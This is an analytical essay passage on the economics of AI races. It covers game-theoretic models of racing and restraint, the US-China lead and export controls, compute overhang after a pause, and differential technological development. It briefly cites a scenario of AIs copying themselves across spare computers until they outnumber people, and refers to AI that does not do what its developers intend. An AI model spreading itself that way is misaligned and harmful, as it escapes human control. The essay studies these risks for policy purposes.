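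This seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh, for whom faster safety progress favours pacing, but safety progress is defined differently in the two models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher threshold lets firms develop faster without any risk, so they give up less by holding back. Making the powerful version less dangerous instead reduces the expected harm from recklessness, and a lower hazard above the threshold favours racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model too. Safety research therefore encourages restraint when it makes careful development faster and discourages it when it makes reckless development less deadly.

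The models also differ on whose systems are dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the more capable firm's technology matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause the disaster. Each state then takes less care, because its own precautions protect it less. When states know nothing about capabilities and enmity is at its maximum, sharing the danger equally between winner and loser halves the safety level their formula gives.

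### How a near finish changes the balance

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that can each develop AGI at a baseline speed or accelerate and take fewer precautions. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, because they share the danger.

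When its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and incurs a shared cost c. If the gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. For example, with A at 100, B at 40 and x at 0.3, the gain is 12. A cost of 10 leaves both countries accelerating, although each would be better off if neither did, while a cost of 20 makes restraint possible. Raising the loser's payoff would also help. If B were 60, the gain would be 8, and a cost of 10 would be enough. *The IAEA Solution*, another model of rivals, describes a pact that works partly because the laggard receives the leader's other discoveries in return for giving up one kind of technology.

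Fudenberg and Koh's basic model has no such dilemma, because pacing can be an equilibrium whenever both firms prefer it to racing. In the RAND game, a country chooses its speed once, so its rival can't respond to an acceleration. A long lag in seeing a rival's progress has a similar effect. With a 6 percent hazard and a three-year lag, both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would prefer pacing but could not sustain it.

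The RAND report also has a repeated version, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn smaller returns until it does. Let C be the return per round from mutual restraint, F the return to a country that accelerates alone, and n the expected number of rounds before AGI arrives. If each country commits to one speed until then, restraint is an equilibrium when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c < n(C − F)

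The left-hand side is what a country that accelerates gains when AGI arrives, and the right-hand side is what it loses before then. An earlier arrival reduces n, so the prize and the danger count for more than the returns in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. Their formula implies this only when the gain from being first exceeds the shared cost, as two cases show.

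| Gain from being first | Shared cost | Return per round | Finish far off (n = 9) | Finish near (n = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | restraint earns 1 more | restraint can hold | restraint fails |
| 12 | 20 | acceleration earns 3 more | restraint fails | restraint can hold |

In the first case, countries are careful when the finish is distant because caution benefits them more in the meantime, but they race for the prize when the finish is near. In the second, quick profits tempt them to accelerate when the finish is distant, but they become careful when it is near because the danger outweighs the prize. The chance of arrival is the same in every round, so the calculation compares races with near and distant finishes rather than following one race as its finish approaches. It also assumes that both countries agree on the size of the prize and of the danger.

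*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper (Root, 2026), models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In a single round, both choose sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as does adding new "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a preemptive strike. Conditions for cooperation could appear only once the model includes shared dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its developers intend.

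## How rivals and leads change the speed

Developers' willingness to slow down depends on how many rivals they have and how far behind those rivals are, and both may change with the arrival date. In Forethought's 2027 scenario, an American company probably leads, while in its 2045 scenario, China is as likely to lead. If developers have fewer rivals and a larger lead when the technology arrives early, they might have more room for caution, even though everybody has had less time to prepare.

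### Spending a lead on caution

In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that if the United States slowed itself down, China would overtake it. He thought the best solution was to use export controls to build a lead. With a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months of it making its systems safe. He admitted that the plan might not work.

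Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a similar case in 2024. He wanted the United States to compete hard for a lead that it could later "cash in" by doing extra work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend). The United States would also use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his argument about the lead to criticise it.

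A developer with a 24-month lead can spend 6 months on safety and still finish 18 months before its rival, while one with a 6-month lead would finish level. The leader also has to slow down at some point, because it spends none of its lead on safety if it uses all of it to finish sooner.

This argument supports early arrival only if leads shrink over time. They might shrink as rivals copy published methods and cheaper chips let more companies enter. But training costs could rise until only one or two companies can afford to continue, and governments can try to widen a lead by slowing the country behind them.

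### Export controls and the American lead over China

US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. They are meant to slow the growth of China's computing power while American companies continue at full speed. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Feith (2026) estimated that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, and thought the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Anthropic credits the American lead in computing power partly to the controls and partly to innovation by American and allied companies.

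Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares two policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies may rent computing power from American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the United States restricts such rentals, stops smuggling and withdraws licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies.

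| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Jensen Huang, a founder of Nvidia, and others object that tighter controls would make China self-reliant sooner. If they are right, the stricter policy might cause the fast growth in the last column. The gap in 2030 would then be 5 times, the same as under the looser policy with slow growth. In 2027, however, the gap is 12 times under the stricter policy and 7 times under the looser one. Controls therefore protect a lead more reliably if AI arrives soon than if it arrives several years later.

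The American lead over China is much smaller in capability than in computing power. If computing power doubled every six months in both countries, a sevenfold gap would put China about 17 months behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones in capability by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put the lead at about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lead could grow to nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger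 one.

Other measures give different results. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. In July the Chinese company Moonshot described its Kimi K3 model as comparable to the best American ones. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire answered that claim by citing a joint assessment by the American and British governments. Some comparisons use open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models as substitutes for Chinese and American ones, since many of the best open models are Chinese. Epoch AI estimates that open models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026.

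None of these estimates comes close to the two years in Amodei's example. The disagreement between them also reduces how much of its lead the United States can use. To be sure of finishing first, a leader has to plan for the smallest plausible lead. If the true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 14 months, it can safely use less than 4 months.

### Why a lead may not lead to caution

A rival that sees the leader working at full speed and restricting the rival's access to chips has no good reason to believe that the leader will slow down later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race too. With Rendall, they doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, but they think it may feel compelled to if the United States insists that a race is under way.

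A rival that speeds up in response to the leader can shrink the lead quickly. Suppose the leader is 12 months from finishing, its rival is 24 months away, and the leader plans to add 6 months of safety work. The leader would finish in month 18, six months ahead. If its efforts prompt the rival to work 25 percent faster, the rival would finish in just over 19 months, and the lead would shrink to about five weeks.

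Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries can easily disagree about who is ahead. They also question whether an American government would use its lead for safety, since the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little interest in alignment. The plan to use a lead this way also assumes that China would not attack before the United States finished. They expect a race to leave less time for alignment research and make the United States and China less willing to collaborate on it.

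A national lead of seven months does little for an American company whose closest rival is another American company a few weeks behind. If the company spends six months on safety, it will fall behind that rival, even if the United States stays ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) therefore proposed that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. In November he called for legislation that would include speed limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) conceded that a company which stays in front to set a good example speeds up the whole field.

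### How much a month of delay is worth

Gan's November 2026 model covers this domestic race. Several laboratories start the takeoff period level with one another, each with its own computing power. Each puts 5 percent of that power into safety research, chooses a share for research on stronger models and uses the rest to serve customers. Gan calls a 50 percent share for stronger models "full speed".

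Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. A year of research at the usual rate cuts the later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been, and six months cuts it to about 60 percent. By these figures, a leader that spends six months of its lead on safety gains less than it would if takeoff began a year later, provided that a month of research before takeoff achieves at least half as much as a month during it. That assumption may be too optimistic. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to study usefully, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

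Slower progress lets researchers know more by the time each new model appears, but it also prolongs exposure to the danger from models already in use. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. At full speed, the extra knowledge removes about 10.8 percent and the longer exposure adds about 2.6 percent, for a net value of 8.3 percent after rounding, where one percent is a change of 0.01 in cumulative hazard. The value is lower on slower paths, where safety research has already removed most of the danger.

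A laboratory compares this benefit with what it would gain by moving faster, which includes getting its money sooner. Gan values that at 3 percent a year, or 0.25 percent a month. If a common rule delayed every laboratory by a month, together they would lose only this 0.25 percent, because one of them would still win the prize for leading the market. They would therefore jointly accept any delay whose benefit is at least 0.25 percent a month.

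A laboratory that slows down alone loses the same 0.25 percent, but if there are three laboratories, it reduces only its own third of the danger. It ignores the benefit to the other two, even though a catastrophe would destroy their businesses too. It will therefore slow down only if the value of a month is at least three times as high, or 0.75 percent.

It also risks losing the prize, which Gan sets at three times the value B of each laboratory's own business. In a level race, each laboratory has a one-in-three chance of winning, so its stake is B plus a third of 3B, or 2B. A month's head start raises its chance of winning by about 1.67 percentage points, which is worth 0.05B, or 2.5 percent of its stake. Adding the 0.25 percent for earlier income gives 2.75 percent. Because the laboratory counts only a third of the danger, the value of a month must be at least three times that, or about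 8.3 percent.

| | Gain from arriving a month sooner | Share of the danger it counts | Slows down if a month is worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| All laboratories under a common rule | 0.25% | all | 0.25% |
| One laboratory, no contest for the prize | 0.25% | one third | 0.75% |
| One laboratory in a contest, counting all the danger from its own research | 2.75% | all | 2.75% |
| One racing laboratory | 2.75% | one third | 8.3% |

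Gan calls these thresholds hurdles. The racing hurdle equals the value of a month at full speed because Gan set the strength of the contest to make them equal. He assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then calculated how much an early arrival must improve their chances to explain that choice. The calculation does not measure how strongly real companies compete. In the model, impatience and ignoring the danger to others cannot by themselves explain such fast development, because together they account for a hurdle of only 0.75 percent.

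### Two, three or five racing laboratories

The results below illustrate a scenario with an 18-month takeoff and a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, both taken from a plan by the AI Futures Project.

| Scenario | Share of computing power for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
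| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three under a common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The hurdle rises from 5.0 percent with two laboratories to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four, because each laboratory takes into account a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to beat. In this model, a development path is therefore safer if AI arrives when only two laboratories can build it than when five can, all else equal.

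The extreme shares are unrealistic. A laboratory that puts 95 percent of its computing power into research and 5 percent into safety has none left for customers and would soon run out of money. The model leaves out income from customers during takeoff. Gan also assumes that adding a laboratory doesn't change the industry's total danger if all the laboratories keep the same pace. If each new laboratory instead adds its own danger, the others may slow down as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in his examples with up to five laboratories.

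Gan's laboratories start level, so he does not test the argument from leads, but his formula for the contest shows how a lead changes the temptation to race. In a level race with two rivals, an extra month's head start is worth 2.5 percent of a laboratory's stake. A seven-month lead hardly changes that figure, lowering it to about 2.4 percent, while a two-year lead roughly halves it to 1.3 percent. The temptation grows again as a laboratory uses up its lead. After it has used six months of a two-year lead, an extra month is worth 1.7 percent.

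Better safety research also makes racing laboratories speed up. If each month of safety research produced 25 percent more knowledge, the risk at full speed would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing laboratories would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, which would bring the risk back up to 66 percent.

### Whether the contest or the shared danger is to blame

Three racing laboratories face a 75 percent risk, which a common rule would reduce to 6 percent. Gan finds that the share of this 69-percentage-point gap caused by the contest for the prize depends on which factor he removes first.

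Removing the contest and making each laboratory count all the danger from its own research together cut the risk from 75 to 6 percent. The share of that reduction due to removing the contest depends on the order of the two changes. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction. If laboratories are first made to count the danger, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction.

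The effects of the two causes multiply. Ignoring two-thirds of the danger triples the hurdle, whatever it was before. This raises the hurdle from 0.25 to 0.75 percent without the contest, and from 2.75 to 8.3 percent with it. Removing either cause therefore has a large effect while the other remains, and whichever is removed first accounts for most of the total reduction. Averaging over the two orders attributes 65 percent of the reduction to removing the contest.

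The contest's share of the gap also depends on the starting level of danger. If full speed carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the contest would account for 69 percent of the gap when removed first and 20 percent when removed second, an average of 44 percent. A policymaker who thinks AI is less dangerous should therefore give relatively more weight to making companies answer for the harm they could cause to others.

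### When takeoff is short

A shorter takeoff makes the race more intense. All cases in the table have three laboratories and the same contest, and differ only in how long takeoff would last if half of all computing power went to research. Each case assumes a 75 percent risk at that speed.

| Takeoff at full speed | Research share when racing | Takeoff when racing | Risk when racing | Takeoff under a common rule | Risk under a common rule |
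|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7.0 months | 77% | 63 months | 9.8% |
| 18 months | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| 36 months | 33% | 39.2 months | 66% | 84 months | 3.8% |

In a 9-month takeoff, the same total danger falls within half the time, so each extra month with a dangerous model adds more danger. Longer exposure adds 6.4 percent for each month of delay at full speed, instead of 2.6 percent. The extra safety knowledge is worth about the same as before, so the value of a month of delay falls from 8.3 to about 4.6 percent, and laboratories have less reason to slow down. In this sense a near finish favours racing, although all the laboratories would still be much safer under a common rule.

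When takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, the 50 percent research share is not an equilibrium at any strength of contest. In a 9-month takeoff, for example, a laboratory whose rivals choose 50 percent does better by going as fast as it can or by slowing almost to a stop.

### Restraint by one laboratory

If one of three laboratories cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the level a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if all three followed the same limit. With a milder limit of 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent if one laboratory adopts it and to 52 percent if all three do, so acting alone achieves only a slightly larger fraction of the full reduction.

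When one laboratory slows down, the others might not slow down at all. Each of them becomes more likely to win. If the prize is large compared with their existing businesses, they now have much more to lose in a catastrophe and become more careful, but if it is small, they speed up. With three laboratories, the dividing line is a prize of three times B. Gan uses exactly this value, so a very small act of restraint would get no response.

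UChicago Harris (2026) describes a more hopeful result from a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn. If one company can convince others that it will move more slowly and carefully, they should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Gan's result suggests this depends on the size of the prize. He also finds that a voluntary pledge to keep to the common speed would not last, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

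### Publishing everything

If every laboratory immediately published its findings about making models more capable, all of them would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. No laboratory could get ahead, so speeding up would not improve its chance of winning the prize. Each laboratory's research would also advance all the others, so one that slowed down would delay the whole industry and reduce the danger from every laboratory. Immediate publication removes both causes of the race, whereas removing the contest alone leaves a research share of 0.33 percent and a 12 percent risk.

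The result holds only if laboratories publish everything immediately. If they published four months late, each discovery would still give the laboratory that made it a temporary head start, and a four-month head start improves the odds against a rival by about 35 percent. A laboratory could also keep its best research private.

Publication conflicts with the plan to use a national lead for safety work, because published findings would also reach Chinese laboratories. Gan leaves this conflict out of the model. If American companies shared their findings only with each other, they could end the domestic contest without helping China, but they would need to keep those findings secret from everyone else.

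### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Gan assumes that each new laboratory brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead assume that firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, and that each firm chooses how to divide its share between speed and safety. With more firms, a larger part of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does. Suppose two firms with 60 engineers each put half of them on speed, while four firms with 30 each put two-thirds on speed. The industry has 120 engineers in both cases, but the number working on safety falls from 60 to 40.

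In both models a more crowded race is more dangerous, though for partly different reasons. In Gan's model, safety spending stays at 5 percent, and extra rivals do harm by making each laboratory advance faster. In the other model, extra rivals also lead firms to take resources away from safety. Under either model, late arrival among many small firms would be worse than early arrival with two large ones, unless the extra years had produced enough safety knowledge or regulation to compensate.

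Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent if two firms race. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20. A firm with an even chance of winning expects −50 if it races. If it drops out and the risk stays the same, it expects −80, because it can still suffer the catastrophe but can no longer win. Dropping out would be better only if it reduced the risk below 25 percent. Dziuda gives this explanation in UChicago Harris's account of the paper, which suggests it may help explain why heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it.

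The number of firms determines whether extra resources make AGI safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. In a crowded race, it makes a catastrophe more likely. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a race among many firms but increase it in a race between two. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider reducing the danger through mergers or a cautious public developer, whose presence could encourage private firms to take more care.

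## Checking whether delay stores up a sudden jump

A court ruling, a change of government or an expiry date in the law could end a limit on AI development. Developers could then use the chips, data and algorithms that had accumulated in the meantime (the "overhang"), and AI might advance in months as far as it otherwise would have in years.

### A two-year halt

Suppose the computing power available for AI doubles every six months, and for two years nobody trains a model larger than today's. Computing power doubles four times during the halt, so when it ends developers can immediately train a model with 16 times the computing power of the last one. Without the halt, they would have reached the same size on the same date, but in four steps, with six months to test the results of each.

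The jump is smaller if governments also limit chip production. When the stock of chips is doubling every six months, factories are adding chips at a rate of 139 percent of the current stock per year. If they keep producing at the rate they had reached when the halt began, in two years they add 2.77 times the stock that existed at that point.

| Chip production during the halt | Computing power after two years |
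|---|---|
| Keeps growing | 16 times |
| Stays at its starting rate | 3.8 times |
| Falls to half its starting rate | 2.4 times |
| Stops | unchanged |

Better algorithms add to the jump because they reduce the computing power needed for a given result. If they cut that requirement to a third every year, the factor of 16 becomes 144 after two years. Even if chip production stopped completely, the jump after two years would still be a factor of 9.

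### The case for an early start

The argument dates back to at least 2010, when Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* examined the claim that cheap hardware would soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises their conclusion. If the software is easy to write, human-level AI appears as soon as somebody can afford a computer large enough to run it. Hardly any hardware is left over for extra copies, so further progress has to wait for better hardware. If the software is hard to write, hardware keeps improving long after it is powerful enough, so the first AI can run in many copies at once. For example, if hardware doubles in power every two years and the software arrives 20 years after the hardware is ready, a budget that would once have run one copy runs about 1,000.

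Sandberg therefore thought it hard to argue for an arrival that was both late and smooth. He considered a late, sharp arrival dangerous because there would be little time to make AI safe and a strong temptation to cut corners to be first.

*Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), by Luke Muehlhauser and Bostrom, describes AIs copying themselves across spare computers until they outnumber people. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom did see one possible advantage in a fast takeoff, because he thought it made a "singleton", a single power in charge of the whole world, more likely.

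In 2023, OpenAI used the argument to justify its own work. Its head, Sam Altman, wrote that many at the company thought an early start and a slow takeoff would be safest. *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes the passage. An early start would leave less computing power unused and make coordination easier, and a slow takeoff would give people time to learn from experience and adapt. The table gives a reason for preferring each combination of start time and takeoff speed.

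| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Early start | Less spare hardware, and time to study working systems | The benefits come soonest, and a shortage of hardware may limit the jump |
| Late start | More years to prepare, and then time to study working systems | More years to prepare, and a leader that may finish before rivals can copy it |

Anyone who cared only about safety and could choose freely would probably pick a late start with a slow takeoff. The case for starting early depends on that combination being unavailable.

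Commenters on LessWrong questioned this. One pointed out that ten years of hard research and a ten-year halt would lead to different amounts of overhang. Another thought that companies in 2023 were far from the limits of what they could spend, so there would be plenty of unused computing power with an early arrival too. Others noted that Altman was raising money for chip factories, which would increase the overhang he had warned about. That is a reason to doubt his motives, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

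OpenAI now gives a different reason for moving quickly. In September 2026, its chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the strongest argument for training much smarter models soon was the need to defend against other people's dangerous AI. He did not mention overhang. He also wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) called the case for speed circular because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI.

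The change is only partial. OpenAI's 2023 statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, already said that developers might have to slow down at critical moments and limit the growth of computing power used for training. Pachocki still believes that most progress on safety comes from work on more capable models. But OpenAI now also wants outside rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) committed the company to promoting international standards for when development should slow or stop.

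### How fast the inputs are growing

OpenAI's own computing power has doubled roughly every six months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At the world's rate, a two-year halt would store up a ninefold increase instead of a sixteenfold one. Epoch AI also finds that growth in the capacity added each quarter has slowed since the boom that followed ChatGPT, from about 6 times a year in 2023 to about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

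Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a study of 231 language models, in which the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency a year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 6.4. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about 6-fold a year.

At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computing power that later models used to match a capability level already reached. This fell 60-fold a year on a weighted average across levels, and 16-fold a year at the median. Matching an existing model is probably easier than going beyond it, so the 60-fold figure is a poor guide to how fast the frontier would move after a halt. It is more relevant to how soon small developers could train a match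 for a model that is dangerous today.

These multiples are easier to judge as months of normal progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that computing power in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. With algorithms improving threefold a year, normal progress is a factor of 15 a year. If the world's chips triple each year during a two-year halt and algorithms improve at their usual pace, the halt stores up a factor of 9 a year, or 81 in total. Since 81 is 15 to the power of 1.62, the jump equals 1.62 years of normal progress, or about 19 months.

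| Yearly growth in chips during the halt | Yearly gain from algorithms | Stored up after two years | Equivalent normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 81 times | 19 months |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 9 times | 10 months |
| none | 3 times | 9 times | 10 months |
| none | 1.5 times | 2.25 times | 4 months |

The lower growth rates are guesses about how a halt might affect investment and research. In every row the jump is shorter than the halt, so AI would still arrive 5 to 20 months later than it would have without a halt. The jump could be larger if developers took over chips that other industries had been using. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they would have room to do this.

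### Would demand for chips fall?

*Against argument from overhang risk*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a pause would reduce investment in chips, factories and research, and that fewer people would enter the field. AI could not catch up quickly after the pause if every input had grown more slowly during it.

A commenter replied that a three-year pause would make the next training run about 32,000 times larger, multiplying 64 for better chips by 64 for better algorithms and 8 for higher spending. The figure for chips is far too high. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, or 2.2 over three years, and that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3 a year, or 27 over three years. With the same factor of 8 for spending, the next training run would be about 475 times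 larger.

The commenter's claim that demand for chips would survive is better supported. Most AI chips are held outside the five leading developers, and those developers need many of their own chips to serve customers. A ban on large training runs would allow these uses to continue. Demand would fall much further if governments also restricted the use of existing models.

There is little historical evidence that delay leads to a large jump. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by rapid catching up. The closest case was the land speed record. Progress nearly stopped between 1939 and 1963, first because of the Second World War and then because private buyers could not easily get jet engines. Jet-powered cars then broke the record repeatedly within two years,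 though they did not quite return to the earlier trend.

Examples are lacking partly because governments seldom lift a ban completely. After biologists paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, strict guidelines replaced the pause. History is therefore better evidence that sudden restarts are rare than that they would be harmless. The land speed record is also a troubling precedent, because racing cars were a tiny part of the market for jet engines, which kept improving without them.

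### Would algorithms keep improving?

Researchers cannot fully test a method meant for very large models without training one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains came from a few changes that help large models much more than small ones. For small training runs, algorithms may have become only about 20 times more efficient in ten years, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for the whole field. A review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also found that the largest advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate.

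This slows progress during a halt, but it could make the restart more abrupt. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency in a small training run but increases it 1,000-fold in a run ten billion times larger. During a halt, such a method might look barely worth using. Its full effect would appear only when large runs resumed, and developers would have had no chance to anticipate it.

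### Safety work and a gradual restart

Safety researchers can use a halt to study existing models, but they lose something if the models that follow arrive all at once. Suppose AI would pass through its most dangerous stages over the next 24 months if nobody stopped. A two-year halt gives researchers 24 months with today's models, and then AI catches up in c months. If a month with the newer models teaches them w times as much as a month with today's, they learn more with the halt when

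24 + cw > 24w

The halt helps only when w is below 1.33 if catching up takes 6 months, below 2 if it takes 12 months, and below 4 if it takes 18 months. If catching up takes the full 24 months, the halt helps at any value of w. The dispute about overhang therefore depends largely on how quickly developers could catch up after a halt.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives reasons to expect capabilities to rise slowly after a delay. A very large training run goes better if the developer did one a tenth of the size the year before, and a developer that has stopped improving its models earns less money and attracts fewer researchers.

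A law can also require a slow climb, and AI Impacts suggests a ceiling on training runs that rises gradually instead of ending on a fixed date. In the first example, developers have 16 times the old computing power when the halt ends, and the stock continues to double every six months. A ceiling that doubles every three months would take two years to catch up with the stock, while one that doubles every six months would never catch up. The sixteenfold gap would then remain for as long as the rule lasts, and a court or a frightened government could lift the ceiling at any time, allowing a sudden jump. Bostrom fears badly designed pauses partly because of this kind of jump.

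### Who stops, and what they stop

A halt by one developer stores up very little potential for a sudden jump. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the company's newest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. If a company's computing power grows fourfold a year, it increases by about 5 percent in two weeks. Conditions that would let a laboratory catch up quickly after a halt make a general halt more dangerous, but they also mean that a company halting alone would lose less of its lead.

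A halt by all developers carries the full risk of overhang, because nobody uses the growing stock of chips for frontier training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a halt, lasting until development is safe. If the rule is a fixed limit on computing power per training run, better algorithms let developers build stronger models within the limit, so algorithmic gains come into use gradually. To stop capability from rising at all, regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and the gains would then accumulate as overhang. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that as dangerous models require less computing power, developers could eventually train them on small clusters that no inspector monitors.

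A limit on chip production prevents most of the accumulation, and developers could not reverse it quickly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and the largest data centres can take four or five. But such a limit also affects everyone else who uses the chips, including hospitals and film studios, and it does not stop work on algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a long shortage of computing power, researchers might turn to methods that work well in small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Those methods would be the hardest to control with any later limit on computing power.

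## Deciding which technology should come first

A pause in AI development does more good if people use it to finish a protective technology. Speeding up the protective technology can have a similar effect without a pause. This approach is called differential technological development, a term that Nielsen (2024) traces to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. It aims to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous.

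Bostrom started from the limits of bans. An imperfect ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may be good enough, because the ozone layer can survive a few violations. But a single violation of a ban on destructive self-replicating machines could be fatal, and he thought a perfect ban would be extremely hard to achieve in a world of many independent powers. People can still influence how fast each technology develops, and therefore which comes first.

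In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg finds an early example in ancient China, where followers of the philosopher Mo Zi taught cities how to withstand sieges, hoping to make wars of conquest impractical. He also imagines technologies arriving in a different order. He sees no strong reason why people could not have invented vaccines before crossing oceans, which would have prevented huge epidemics in the Americas.

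### Four kinds of technology

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues restate the idea for governments and research funders, and distinguish four kinds of technology.

| Kind | What it does | Example from energy | Example from biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes harm or could cause a catastrophe | Coal power stations | A virus modified to spread more easily |
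| Safety | Changes the risky technology so that it does less harm | Carbon capture at the power station | A weak point built into the modified virus |
| Defensive | Reduces the harm without changing the risky technology | Flood barriers | A vaccine against the whole family of viruses |
| Substitute | Offers similar benefits with less risk | Solar power | Research on a harmless relative of the virus |

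Safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes depend on the cooperation of different people. A safety technology works only if the people in charge of the risky technology install it and use it properly. In the 1960s, for example, the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with locks that required a code. According to Sandberg, the military resented the locks and may have set the codes to all zeros. A defensive technology depends mainly on the people it protects, and a substitute depends on users who are willing to switch.

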